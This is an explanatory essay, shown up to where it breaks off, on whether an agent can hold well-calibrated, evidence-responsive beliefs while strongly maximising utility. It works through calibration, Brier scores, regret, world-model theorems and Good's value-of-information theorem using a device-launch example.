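# Can an Agent with Well-Calibrated, Evidence-Responsive Beliefs Also Be a Strong Utility Maximiser?

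## What it means for an agent to believe well and to maximise utility

Decision theory treats an agent as something that has beliefs about the world and preferences among outcomes, and chooses between acts based on both. Two standards of rationality apply to such an agent. Epistemic rationality is holding the beliefs that the evidence supports, and instrumental rationality is choosing what best serves one's goals, given one's beliefs. Philosophers dispute whether epistemic rationality is a form of instrumental rationality. A weather forecaster whose forecasts fit the evidence meets the epistemic standard even if she never acts on them. A gambler with foolish opinions about horses can still meet the instrumental standard, so long as his bets are the best ones given those opinions.

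In the textbook model of rational choice, an agent can keep its beliefs calibrated and responsive to evidence while pursuing its goals as hard as it can, and better beliefs make for better choices. Doubts about whether an agent can do both well come from situations that the simplest version of the model leaves out, such as those in which learning uses up resources, the agent has to predict its own choices, or other people reward it for what it believes. Stating these doubts precisely requires a few definitions, nearly all of which can be illustrated with one small example.

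### The launch decision

An engineer must decide whether to launch a device that may have a fault. Her *credence* that it is faulty, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3. Launching is worth +100 if the device is sound and −200 if it is faulty. Cancelling is worth 0 either way.

The *expected utility* of an act is the sum over its outcomes of their utility, each weighted by its probability given the act. For launching, this is

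0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 10.

Since 10 is greater than 0, she should launch. If her credence in a fault is p, the expected utility of launching is 100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p, which is positive whenever p is below 1/3. Her credence of 0.3 is close to that threshold, and she should cancel if it were 0.34.

### What makes credences good

Suppose the engineer faces a hundred such devices, gives each a 0.3 probability of a fault, and thirty turn out faulty. Then she is *calibrated*, meaning that a fraction q of the propositions she holds with credence q are true. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a more general definition, on which predictions are calibrated for a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. The familiar definition applies this to sets of events that all received the same prediction. Under both definitions,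 calibration depends on how many of the events in a set happen, not on which ones.

*Accuracy* is how close credences come to the truth, case by case. It is usually measured by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. For example, a credence of 0.3 that a device is faulty scores 0.09 if the device is sound and 0.49 if it is faulty.

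A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be nearly useless. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, the second because it rains on half the days. But the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25, which anyone could get by knowing only that it rains half the time. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces the argument to work by DeGroot, Fienberg and Dawid around 1980.

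The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, both computed by grouping days with the same forecast into bins. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each bin's forecast and the actual frequency of rain in that bin. The refinement part is the average variance of the weather within bins, so it is low when a forecaster groups similar days together. This split explains what goes wrong when a forecaster always announces the base rate. Her calibration part is zero because her single bin's forecast matches the frequency of rain, but she has not separated the rainier days from the drier ones.

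A badly calibrated forecaster can also be more accurate than a calibrated one. In Foster and Hart's example, one forecaster announces a 75% chance of rain on odd days and 25% on even ones. His forecasts separate the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly, but both percentages are wrong. His Brier score is 1/16, much better than that of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. Anyone who notices the pattern can correct his forecasts by relabelling them, whereas relabelling can't improve a forecast that is the same every day. A 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra further weakens calibration as a test of expertise. It shows that a randomised procedure can produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, with no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score and not by calibration alone, though they still consider calibration useful.

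The Brier score is also a good measure because it is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that an agent's expected score is best when she reports her actual credence, provided that the report does not affect the outcome. If the engineer's credence in a fault is 0.3 and she reports x, her expected Brier score is 0.3(1 − x)² + 0.7x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.3)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when x is 0.3. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between her report and the truth, her expected penalty would be 0.3(1 − x) + 0.7x = 0.3 + 0.4x. She would then do best to report 0, even though she is not certain that there is no fault.

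Proper scores also give a reason why credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose the engineer has credence 0.3 that the device is faulty and 0.8 that it is sound, which adds up to more than 1. Her two squared errors sum to 1.13 if the device is faulty and 0.13 if it is sound. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would have given 1.125 and 0.125, which is more accurate in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the general theorem, which applies to any measure of this kind that is continuous and strictly proper. A measure is strictly proper if one's actual credence is the only best report. Under such a measure, for each non-probabilistic set of credences there is a probabilistic set that is more accurate in every possible state of the world, and no set is more accurate than a probabilistic one in every state.

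These measures score credences at a single moment. *Evidential responsiveness* concerns how credences change: the agent revises them as the evidence requires, whatever it would like to be true. The standard rule is *conditionalisation*, which sets the new credence in H after learning E equal to the old credence in H given E. Suppose 40 of the hundred devices come from an older production line and 24 of those are faulty, while 6 of the 60 from the newer line are faulty. Before the engineer knows where a device was made, her credence that it is both from the older line and faulty is 0.24, and her credence that it is from the older line is 0.4. If she learns that it is from the older line, her credence in a fault should rise to 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. If she learns that it is from the newer line, it should fall to 0.06/0.6 = 0.1. *Conditionalization*, a chapter written for the *Blackwell Companion to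 Epistemology*, explains the idea behind the rule: what we learn should reflect what we had already supposed. The engineer already thought a fault 60% likely on the supposition that the device was from the older line, so she should think it 60% likely once she learns that it is.

In the production-line example, the difference between calibration and accuracy affects the launch decision. The engineer launches whenever the stated probability of a fault is below 1/3. Here are three forecasters advising on the hundred devices.

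| What the forecaster goes by | Stated probability of a fault | Average Brier score | Devices launched | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.3 for all 100 | 0.21 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Production line | 0.6 for 40 older, 0.1 for 60 newer | 0.15 | 60 | 4,200 |
| Full knowledge of each device | 1 for 30 faulty, 0 for 70 sound | 0 | 70 | 7,000 |

All three are perfectly calibrated. The base-rate forecaster is somewhat useful, because the engineer can conclude from 0.3 that launching every device is better than launching none. But it can't help her tell one device from another. It also doesn't respond to evidence, since it still forecasts 0.3 when told that a device came from the older line.

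Accuracy in a single case depends partly on luck. An engineer who conditionalises correctly and arrives at a 0.1 probability of failure has made no mistake, but if the device then fails, she gets a very poor score of 0.81. Accuracy is therefore only weak evidence of believing well unless it is measured over many cases.

### Who does what in a choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The theory has three components: a utility function that ranks outcomes, a probability function over events, and a norm that combines the two to rank acts. On the standard view, the probabilities are the agent's credences, which should be based on the evidence.

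This division means the engineer should express her caution in her utilities. If a failed launch would be worth −400 instead of −200, the threshold drops from 1/3 to 1/5, and she should cancel. Her credence in a fault stays at 0.3, since nothing has happened to make a fault more likely. If she also raised it to 0.5 "to be on the safe side", she would be counting the same danger twice. Keeping credences and utilities separate also lets people with different goals share a forecast. In Höltgen's example, a person loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by going without it on a wet one, so they should carry it whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.25. Somebody who minds the rain less can use the same forecast with a higher threshold.

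The rule for combining credences and utilities does not restrict where the credences come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the orthodox theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Suppose the engineer badly wants to launch and has talked herself into a credence of 0.01 in a fault. Given that credence, launching has an expected utility of 97, and she maximises expected utility by launching. An agent can therefore maximise expected utility without believing well. The standard for good belief has to come from somewhere else, which is part of why the relation between the two needs an argument.

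On one reading of the theory, this division is less real than it looks. If an agent's preferences among acts are complete and transitive and satisfy a few further axioms, a representation theorem guarantees that the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility relative to exactly one probability function, with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and its unit. (Dividing the engineer's payoffs by 100, for example, leaves the threshold at 1/3.) Some theorists hold that the probabilities are nothing more than this pattern of preference. On that view, it is hard to see how a belief could be bad for an agent apart from the choices it summarises. The possibility of conflict between believing well and maximising utility makes most sense if credences are real states of the agent that evidence can shape and other people might detect.

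### What "strong" adds

So far the engineer has only picked the better of two acts, which doesn't require a powerful optimiser. A *strong maximiser* searches a large set of options or plans and takes the one with the highest expected utility. In her place, it would also consider replacing the part most likely to fail, launching the newer devices first, delaying a month, and long sequences of such steps. If it found a plan with an expected utility of 10, it would keep searching if a better one might exist.

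Maximising contrasts with satisficing, a notion Herbert Simon introduced in 1955. A satisficer looks for an alternative that meets some aspiration level, not for the best one. An engineer content with any plan worth at least 5 would accept launching and stop looking. *Satisficing*, a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, finds the approach typically inferior to optimising under risk, where the probabilities are known, but often highly effective under uncertainty.

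A maximiser's strength depends on long-term planning as well as wide search. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that the more an AI's performance depends on making long-term plans and revising them when it meets obstacles, the more consistently it will steer towards particular outcomes. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) treats strength as a combination of self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. He thinks expected utility maximisation is too limited a framework to capture goal-directed behaviour.

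*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures goal-directedness as how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by supposing that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right. It scores 0 if it moves at random, 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, if it always does. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score measures how systematic the behaviour is, not how well things go for the mouse. The score also cannot separate beliefs from goals, since a mouse with poor eyesight and a mouse with little appetite could both score 0.19.

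*Regret* is how much less utility an agent earns than the best policy in a stated class would have earned. Suppose the engineer launches all hundred devices and earns 1,000. If the class contains only "launch all" and "cancel all", her regret is 0. If it also contains the policy of launching only the newer devices, her regret is 3,200. If it contains every possible pattern of launching and cancelling, her regret is 6,000, because one of those patterns launches exactly the seventy sound devices. As Höltgen points out, d yes-or-no decisions allow 2^d such patterns, and only perfect discrimination could ensure picking the best. A regret figure therefore means little without knowing the class, and against a rich enough class even an ideal reasoner with limited evidence will have high regret.

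### Three different questions

People who ask whether good beliefs and strong maximising go together may be asking any of three questions, which could have different answers.

We can test whether good beliefs help a maximiser by holding the engineer's goals and options fixed, varying only her credences, and comparing how much utility she ends up with. The table above shows a case where they do help, since going by the production line instead of the base rate raised her utility from 1,000 to 4,200.

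Whether a maximiser seeks good beliefs depends on what she must give up to get them. A test before launch might take money or time worth more to her than the better decision it would allow. An agent could therefore maximise utility perfectly while remaining ignorant of facts that would improve her decision.

A maximiser can have a reason to want worse beliefs than it has. Suppose a backer will fund the engineer only if she is sincerely certain that the device is sound, and he can tell whether she is. Her well-founded credence of 0.3 in a fault then loses her the funding, whatever she does with the device. This is a much stranger predicament than facing an overpriced test. An engineer who declines the test keeps her credence of 0.3 and may welcome the result if someone gives it to her, whereas the engineer with the backer has a reason to want to be rid of that credence.

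## How accurate beliefs pay off in decisions

Better forecasts raised the engineer's utility in the production-line example. In general, how much accuracy helps depends on how many different decisions the agent bases on the same beliefs. An agent with only one decision to make can be wrong about a lot without losing utility. If it might face any decision, every error could lower its utility, and an observer can infer from its good choices which facts it must have got right.

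### Errors that cross a threshold

The engineer launches when her credence in a fault is below 1/3. Suppose the evidence supports a fault probability of p and her credence is q. If p and q are on the same side of 1/3, the error doesn't change her decision, so she loses nothing. If they are on opposite sides, her expected loss is 300 × |p − 1/3|. For example, when the evidence supports 0.3, a credence of 0.01 is a bad mistake by epistemic standards, but she still launches. A credence of 0.34 is much closer to 0.3, but it makes her cancel, for an expected loss of 10. If she launches a device from the older line (p = 0.6) on a credence of 0.3, her expected loss is 80.

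Other decisions have other thresholds, and adding up the losses over all of them gives the Brier score. The derivation goes back to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Suppose that taking a precaution against some event loses c if the event doesn't occur, and that failing to take it loses 1 − c if the event does occur. An agent with credence q in the event expects to lose (1 − q)c if she takes the precaution and q(1 − c) if she doesn't, so she takes it whenever q is greater than c. In the launch decision, the precaution is cancelling. Cancelling needlessly loses 100 and failing to cancel when necessary loses 200, and dividing both by 300 gives c = 1/3.

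Now suppose the event occurs. The agent pays only in those decisions where c was above her credence, and there she pays 1 − c. Over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this adds up to

∫ (1 − c) dc, from c = q to c = 1, which is (1 − q)²/2.

If the event does not occur, she loses c wherever c was below q, and the total is q²/2. Both results are half the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the average loss from relying on a credence when the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the evidence supports p, holding q instead adds (p − q)²/2 to her expected loss, which is therefore lowest only when q equals p. An agent who might face any of these decisions has a practical reason to match her credence exactly to the evidence, even if she doesn't value truth for its own sake.

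The even spread is an assumption, though. Schervish showed that other proper scoring rules correspond to other weightings of the thresholds. The logarithmic score, −log q when the event occurs, comes from the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is largest near 0 and 1. The weighting matters for rare disasters. An operator might shut down a plant whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 1 in 5,000. Credences of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 then lead to opposite choices, but if no accident happens, their Brier scores differ by only about a millionth.

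For the same reason, a better Brier score does not guarantee better results in a particular decision. In the example of the hundred devices, the true fault rates are 0.6 for the older line and 0.1 for the newer. Suppose two forecasters both say 0.1 for the newer devices, but the first says 0.32 for the older ones and the second says 0.95. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.18 against 0.20. But 0.32 is just below the threshold, so an engineer who uses the first forecast launches everything and earns 1,000. If she uses the second, she cancels the older devices and earns 4,200.

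The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same arithmetic to outright belief by treating believing as an act. If a true belief is worth R, a false one −W, and suspending judgment 0, then believing has the higher expected value when one's credence exceeds W/(R + W). Two people with a credence of 0.65 can therefore differ. Someone with R = 2 and W = 3 has a threshold of 0.6 and should believe, while someone with R = 1 and W = 2 has a threshold of 2/3 and should suspend judgment. A person who says only "I believe it" reveals which side of their own threshold their credence falls on, so a listener with a different threshold needs to know the credence itself.

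### Calibration and regret

The engineer usually can't look up the probability that the evidence supports, but she can check whether her forecaster is calibrated. If the forecasts are calibrated and she always chooses the best act according to them, she will have no *swap regret*. Swap regret is the most utility an agent could have gained by following a rule such as "every time I launched, cancel instead", or the reverse.

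In the bin of 40 devices with a forecast of 0.6, exactly 24 are faulty. The engineer cancelled them all because cancelling is best at 0.6, and since 0.6 is also the actual frequency, no other single act would have done better across the bin. Launching them would have earned 16 × 100 − 24 × 200 = −3,200. She launched the 60 devices with a forecast of 0.1 and earned 4,200, where cancelling would have earned 0. Any swap rule changes what she does in one or more whole bins. It can't raise her earnings in any of them, so it can't raise her total. The same argument works with more acts or different payoffs, but it assumes that her choices don't affect which devices are faulty.

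Approximate calibration still limits the loss from following forecasts. If a bin's forecast differs from the actual frequency by some gap, following it loses at most 300 times that gap per device. Foster and Vohra used this link in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997) to show that if players in a repeated game each respond as well as possible to calibrated forecasts of the others' actions, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no player could gain by applying a swap rule.

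This is still a modest guarantee. The forecaster who says 0.3 for every device also leaves the engineer with no swap regret. She launches all hundred, and replacing every launch with a cancellation would reduce her payoff from 1,000 to 0. Her swap regret doesn't include the 3,200 she missed out on, because earning it would require treating older and newer devices differently, and no swap rule can do that when she has treated them all alike. Foster and Vohra's knowledge-free procedure would also bring her average swap regret towards zero.

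To do better, she needs forecasts with finer bins. If one calibrated forecaster subdivides another's bins, as the production-line forecaster subdivides the base-rate forecaster's single bin, then an agent relying on the finer forecasts does at least as well at every threshold. (This is closely related to I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility.)

### Asking only for the calibration that decisions need

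Full calibration also asks for more than decisions require. With many possible outcomes, a forecast is a whole list of probabilities, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the length of the list. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed *decision calibration* instead, which groups cases by the act that the forecasts lead to. For the engineer, the forecasts must add up to the right number of faults among the devices she launches, and likewise among those she cancels. (Picking whichever option has the highest of many noisy estimates tends to violate this, because the estimates that come out on top are usually too high.)

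Suppose a forecaster gives each older device a 0.6 probability of being faulty but divides the newer ones at random, giving thirty of them 0.05 and the other thirty 0.15. One in ten is faulty in both groups of thirty, so both of these forecasts are miscalibrated. The engineer still launches all sixty newer devices and earns the 4,200 she expects. The miscalibration does no harm at her current payoffs, but it could at others. If a failed launch were worth −1,150, she would launch only devices with a fault probability below 0.08, which are the thirty marked 0.05. She would expect to gain 1,125 from them but would lose 750.

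Decision calibration therefore requires the forecaster to know roughly what decisions to expect. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, considered a forecaster who knows nothing about the user's utilities. Their measure is the largest regret that any user with bounded payoffs could have from trusting the forecasts, compared with the best single act in hindsight. Every user's average regret vanishes over time if and only if this measure, averaged over the forecasts, does. They also gave a procedure whose total error over T forecasts grows like √T. Ordinary calibration is harder, since Qiao and Valiant showed in 2021 that no procedure can guarantee a total calibration error growing more slowly than about T^0.528. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Predict to Minimize Swap Regret for All Payoff-Bounded Tasks*, then got close to √T for swap regret as well, so a forecaster can give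 every such user the benefits of calibration faster than it can become calibrated.

Choices can change abruptly at a threshold, so even tiny forecast errors can lead to large losses. Suppose 33 of 99 devices are faulty, and a forecaster puts the probability of a fault at 0.33 for each faulty device and 0.34 for each sound one. Moving every forecast by less than 0.01, to 1/3, would make them perfectly calibrated, so by some measures this forecaster is very nearly calibrated. But the engineer launches exactly the faulty devices and loses 6,600. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) proposes adding noise to the forecasts so that tiny differences no longer determine the choice. A forecaster at distance ε from calibration then causes decision losses of order √ε. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*,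 smoothed the user's choices instead. They found that the amount of data needed for decision calibration then doesn't grow with the number of quantities being forecast, whereas it does for users who switch abruptly.

### Small errors in long plans

All of these results treat decisions one at a time. A strong maximiser makes long plans, in which an error at one step can spoil everything after it. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out how bad this can get for an agent that optimises perfectly but whose beliefs about what will happen next may be off by up to ε at each step. The agent earns between 0 and 1 per step and discounts each further step by a factor γ, so it can earn at most 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case it loses, up to a constant factor,

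2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.01, this worst-case loss is 1.65 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, and 99.5 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99. In the worst case, then, a 1% error could lose a short-term planner about a sixth of the possible value and a long-term planner nearly all of it.

The loss at least doesn't grow over time, even if the agent can rewrite itself, because the agent only makes changes that look good according to its almost correct beliefs. An agent with perfect beliefs that optimises slightly carelessly can accept a self-modification that is slightly bad from today's point of view but makes it much worse later, so its worst-case loss grows exponentially. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound reaches its maximum of 10 after about 67 steps. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do this badly.

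### Working back from choices to beliefs

Two theorems from Google DeepMind reverse the direction of the argument so far, going from good choices to good beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room warm without any model of how heating works. If someone wires its output to an air conditioner, it chills the room, and it runs the air conditioner harder as the room gets colder. An agent that kept succeeding through changes like this would have to keep track of what each mechanism does.

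Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, made this precise for an agent with a single decision. They assume that the decision doesn't alter the facts its payoff depends on, and that no one choice is best whatever those facts are. The agent must have regret of at most δ under every *local intervention*, an outside change that fixes a variable or resets it as a function of its own value, and under random mixtures of such changes, always knowing which change is in force. An observer who knows the agent's utility function and the list of variables can then use its choices alone to recover an approximate model of what causes what and with what probabilities. The model's errors shrink to zero as δ does, in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, a causal model with small errors is enough to choose with small regret after any of these changes.

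An observer can recover an agent's belief by finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose he knows the engineer's payoffs and wants to learn what fault rate she is acting on for the older line. He offers her a device that comes from the older line with probability α and is otherwise one he has repaired, which is certain to be sound. If the older line's fault rate is f, the chance of a fault is αf, and she should launch while αf is below 1/3. He raises α gradually and sees her switch to cancelling at α = 5/9, so f is (1/3)/(5/9) = 0.6. For the newer line, where she would launch anyway, he mixes in devices he has deliberately broken. If she keeps her regret only to within 3 units, she might switch a little early or late, and his estimate of f for the older line would fall between 0.58 and 0.62.

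The observer learns which variables cause which by forcing one at a time. Suppose overheating and a cracked seal both affect the payoff. If forcing a device to overheat changes the probability of a crack implied by the agent's choices, but forcing a crack doesn't change the implied probability of overheating, then overheating causes cracks, not the reverse. If the agent is allowed some regret, the recovered model can miss the weakest causal links.

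Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their agent acts repeatedly in a world with finitely many states, all visible to it. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and for each goal the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its policy then determines the probability p of each transition to within

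√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the error could be 0.2 on goals with 101 sub-goals but at most 0.02 on goals with 10,001 sub-goals, so even poor long-term competence requires an accurate model.

An experimenter can again recover a probability by finding where the agent's choice switches. For example, a robot faces a door that opens on 30% of attempts. The experimenter gives it two ways to succeed. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. When k is 10 the robot should press blue, and when k is 50 it should press red. The best policy switches at k = 30, the median number of openings, so the experimenter can infer the probability of 0.3 without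 watching any attempts. Even a robot that achieves only half the best possible success rate has to switch between 28 and 32, because outside that range one option is more than twice as likely to succeed as the other.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

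The theorem covers only agents that don't randomise. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that do, so long as δ is below one half. The limit is there because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the buttons succeeds half the time whatever k is, without knowing anything about how often the door opens. Cifuentes also covers worlds the agent sees only in part, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

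### What the theorems leave open

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which is optimal for every goal about the next state, but not for goals further ahead, need not have learned any transition probabilities. It only has to know which act is most likely to succeed, and knowing this does not bound the probabilities themselves. The engineer facing the observer's mixtures also chooses just once, but there the observer can use the known payoffs and vary α to measure the probabilities.

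The new theorems also don't cover agents with narrow goals. If the engineer only decides about launches, and the payoffs never change, she only needs to know which devices fall below 1/3. An older result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), is often said to prove that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, but Richens and colleagues point out that a policy of doing the same thing in every state could satisfy it. The new theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds across many goals or many changes. That is a strong assumption, although the proof for goals needs only a small set of simple goals for each transition.

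These results don't require an agent to know facts that don't matter to any of its goals. Richens and Everitt recover only the variables that influence utility. If the colour of a device's casing has no effect on anything the engineer cares about, she can be completely wrong about it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise assumes that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Rare events are a more worrying gap. For a transition with probability 0.001, at n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.005, so a competent agent could treat the event as impossible.

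Recovering a model from an agent's behaviour also doesn't establish that the agent believes it. Both Levine and Richens and colleagues stress that the model is implicit in what the agent does, and that the agent may not represent it internally or plan with it. The observer also has to know the agent's goals. An engineer who cancels a launch might have a credence of 0.4 in a fault and value a failed launch at −200, or have a credence of 0.25 and value it at −400. Levine notes that an observer can't tell such pairings apart from behaviour without further assumptions.

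The theorems also establish little about whether an agent's beliefs respond to evidence. In the 2025 setting, the agent sees everything and the probabilities never change, so an agent that would revise its beliefs on new evidence can behave exactly like one that has memorised the right answers and would never revise them. But in a partly hidden world, an agent has to use its observations to work out what state it is in.

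## Whether a maximiser always wants free evidence

An agent that uses observations to infer the state of the world must also decide when to observe. If evidence is free, it seems that a maximiser should always observe before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should make new observations. As Neth notes in *Rational Aversion to Information*, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had given similar arguments.

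Evidence is *free* in Good's sense if getting it uses up no money, time or opportunities and doesn't change the available acts or their payoffs. Whether a rational agent could ever have reason to refuse it depends on the assumptions in Good's proof.

### Good's proof

Suppose the engineer can test the device for free before deciding whether to launch. The test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, whether the device is sound or faulty. Her credence in a fault is 0.3, so she expects a "faulty" result with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If she gets one, conditionalising raises her credence from 0.3 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. A "sound" result lowers it from 0.3 to 0.03/0.66, or about 0.05.

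| Test result | Probability | Credence in a fault afterwards | Expected utility of launching | Expected utility of cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 0.66 | 0.05 | 86.4 | 0 |
| "Faulty" | 0.34 | 0.79 | −138.2 | 0 |

If she chooses now, she has to pick one act for both rows. Launching is worth 0.66 × 86.4 + 0.34 × (−138.2) = 57 − 47 = 10, and cancelling is worth 0, so her best option is worth 10. If she tests first, she can launch after a "sound" result and cancel after a "faulty" one, which is worth 57 + 0 = 57.

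The general proof has the same form. Write P(e) for the probability of result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that result. The two options are worth:

choosing now: max over a of Σ P(e) EU(a | e)

choosing after learning: Σ P(e) × [max over a of EU(a | e)]

An agent that chooses after learning gets the average of the maxima, which is never smaller than the maximum of an average it would get by choosing now.

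1. Let a* be the act she would choose now. Her present credences are the average of the credences she would have after each result, weighted by how likely the results are. The value of a* is therefore the average of EU(a* | e).
2. After any result e, she can still choose a*. She picks whatever is best given e, so she expects at least EU(a* | e).
3. This holds for every result, so it also holds on average.

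Learning is strictly better unless a single act is best whatever the result. (Schwarz's post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* reverses the inequality in one sentence.) Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income. If the government can give each state the tax regime that suits that state best, total income will be at least as high as under any single national regime.

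The theorem is about expected utility, so the engineer can still be unlucky. Over a hundred launches like this one, she should expect the test to prevent 27 failures worth −200 each and to make her cancel 7 sound devices worth 100 each, for a net gain of 4,700, or 47 per device. A test that errs between about 46% and 54% of the time is worth nothing to her, because she would launch whatever the result. If she knows that a test is wrong 90% of the time, she can reverse its results, which makes it as useful as a test that is right 90% of the time.

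She also values the test by her own credences, which may be poorly supported by the evidence. Suppose her credence in a fault is 0.01, lower than the evidence supports. A "faulty" result would raise it only to 0.08, well below 1/3, so she would launch anyway. She would therefore expect to gain nothing from the test, although by the evidence it is worth 47. An overconfident maximiser thus satisfies Good's theorem but has no reason to seek the evidence that would correct her.

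### Better and worse tests

Good's theorem compares a free test with no test. Comparing two free tests requires a stronger result, which the statistician David Blackwell had already proved in 1951. It uses the idea of a *garbling*. One test is a garbling of another if you can reproduce its results by adding random noise to the other test's results, where the noise doesn't depend on the facts being tested. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives the example of Ben, who has poor eyesight and copies out an exam date that his teacher wrote down. His copy can't be more informative about the date than the teacher's note.

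The engineer could garble her 90% reliable test into an 80% reliable one by reversing its result at random one time in eight, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. The 80% test is worth 44 to her and the 90% test 57. By Blackwell's theorem, every expected-utility maximiser does at least as well with a test as with a garbling of it, whatever her payoffs and initial credences. The theorem also includes the converse, that if every such agent would do at least as well with one test as with another, the second is a garbling of the first. Good's theorem is a special case, because a "test" that always gives the same result is a garbling of every test.

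Many pairs of tests can't be compared in this way. Suppose one test catches every fault but flags 20% of sound devices, while another never flags a sound device but misses 20% of faults. At the engineer's payoffs, the first is worth 56 and the second 58. If a failed launch were worth −400, the first would still be worth 56, but the second would be worth only 46. Neither test can be ranked as more informative in general, because which one is more useful depends on the decision.

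### What the proof takes for granted

In the launch example, the proof relies on several assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- The payoffs are the same whether or not the engineer has seen the result.
- Whether she looks has no bearing on whether the device is faulty, either as a cause or as a clue.
- The possible results exclude one another, and she learns exactly which one occurred.
- She has a single precise credence in each proposition, and her present credence is the average of the credences she might have after learning.
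- She ranks acts by expected utility.
- She is certain that after seeing the result she will conditionalise on it and maximise expected utility.

Each of these can fail, and philosophers have found cases where an agent then does better, by her own lights, to remain ignorant.

### Spoilers and predictors

Schwarz gives four counterexamples, the first adapted from Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*. In *Crime Novel*, you can read a crime novel or a biography, and you can find out who the novel's villain is before you choose. The novel is worth 10 if you don't know who the villain is and 2 if you do, and the biography is worth 6. If you choose without finding out, you read the novel and get 10. If you find out first, you read the biography and get 6. You should therefore refuse to find out, whichever decision theory you follow.

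The usual reply is that this information isn't free. Bradley and Steele say so themselves, since learning who the villain is changes how much the reader enjoys the book. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes it as Bayesian lore that all apparent exceptions to Good's principle are cases like this, where the information only seems free.

Schwarz thinks the case also exposes a problem with how the proof represents learning. Knowing that the butler did it spoils the novel, but the fact itself doesn't, so conditionalising on that fact alone would leave you expecting to enjoy the book. Each possible piece of evidence must therefore include the fact that you have learned it. But then the possibilities no longer cover everything that might be true, since none of them is true if you stay ignorant. Schwarz argues that this holds for all realistic learning. The problem is usually harmless,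 since an engineer's knowing a test result doesn't make the device any more likely to be faulty.

The act of looking at evidence matters when somebody has predicted whether you will look. Decision theorists disagree about how to treat such cases. In *causal decision theory*, you judge an act by what it would cause, while in *evidential decision theory* you judge it by what it is evidence for.

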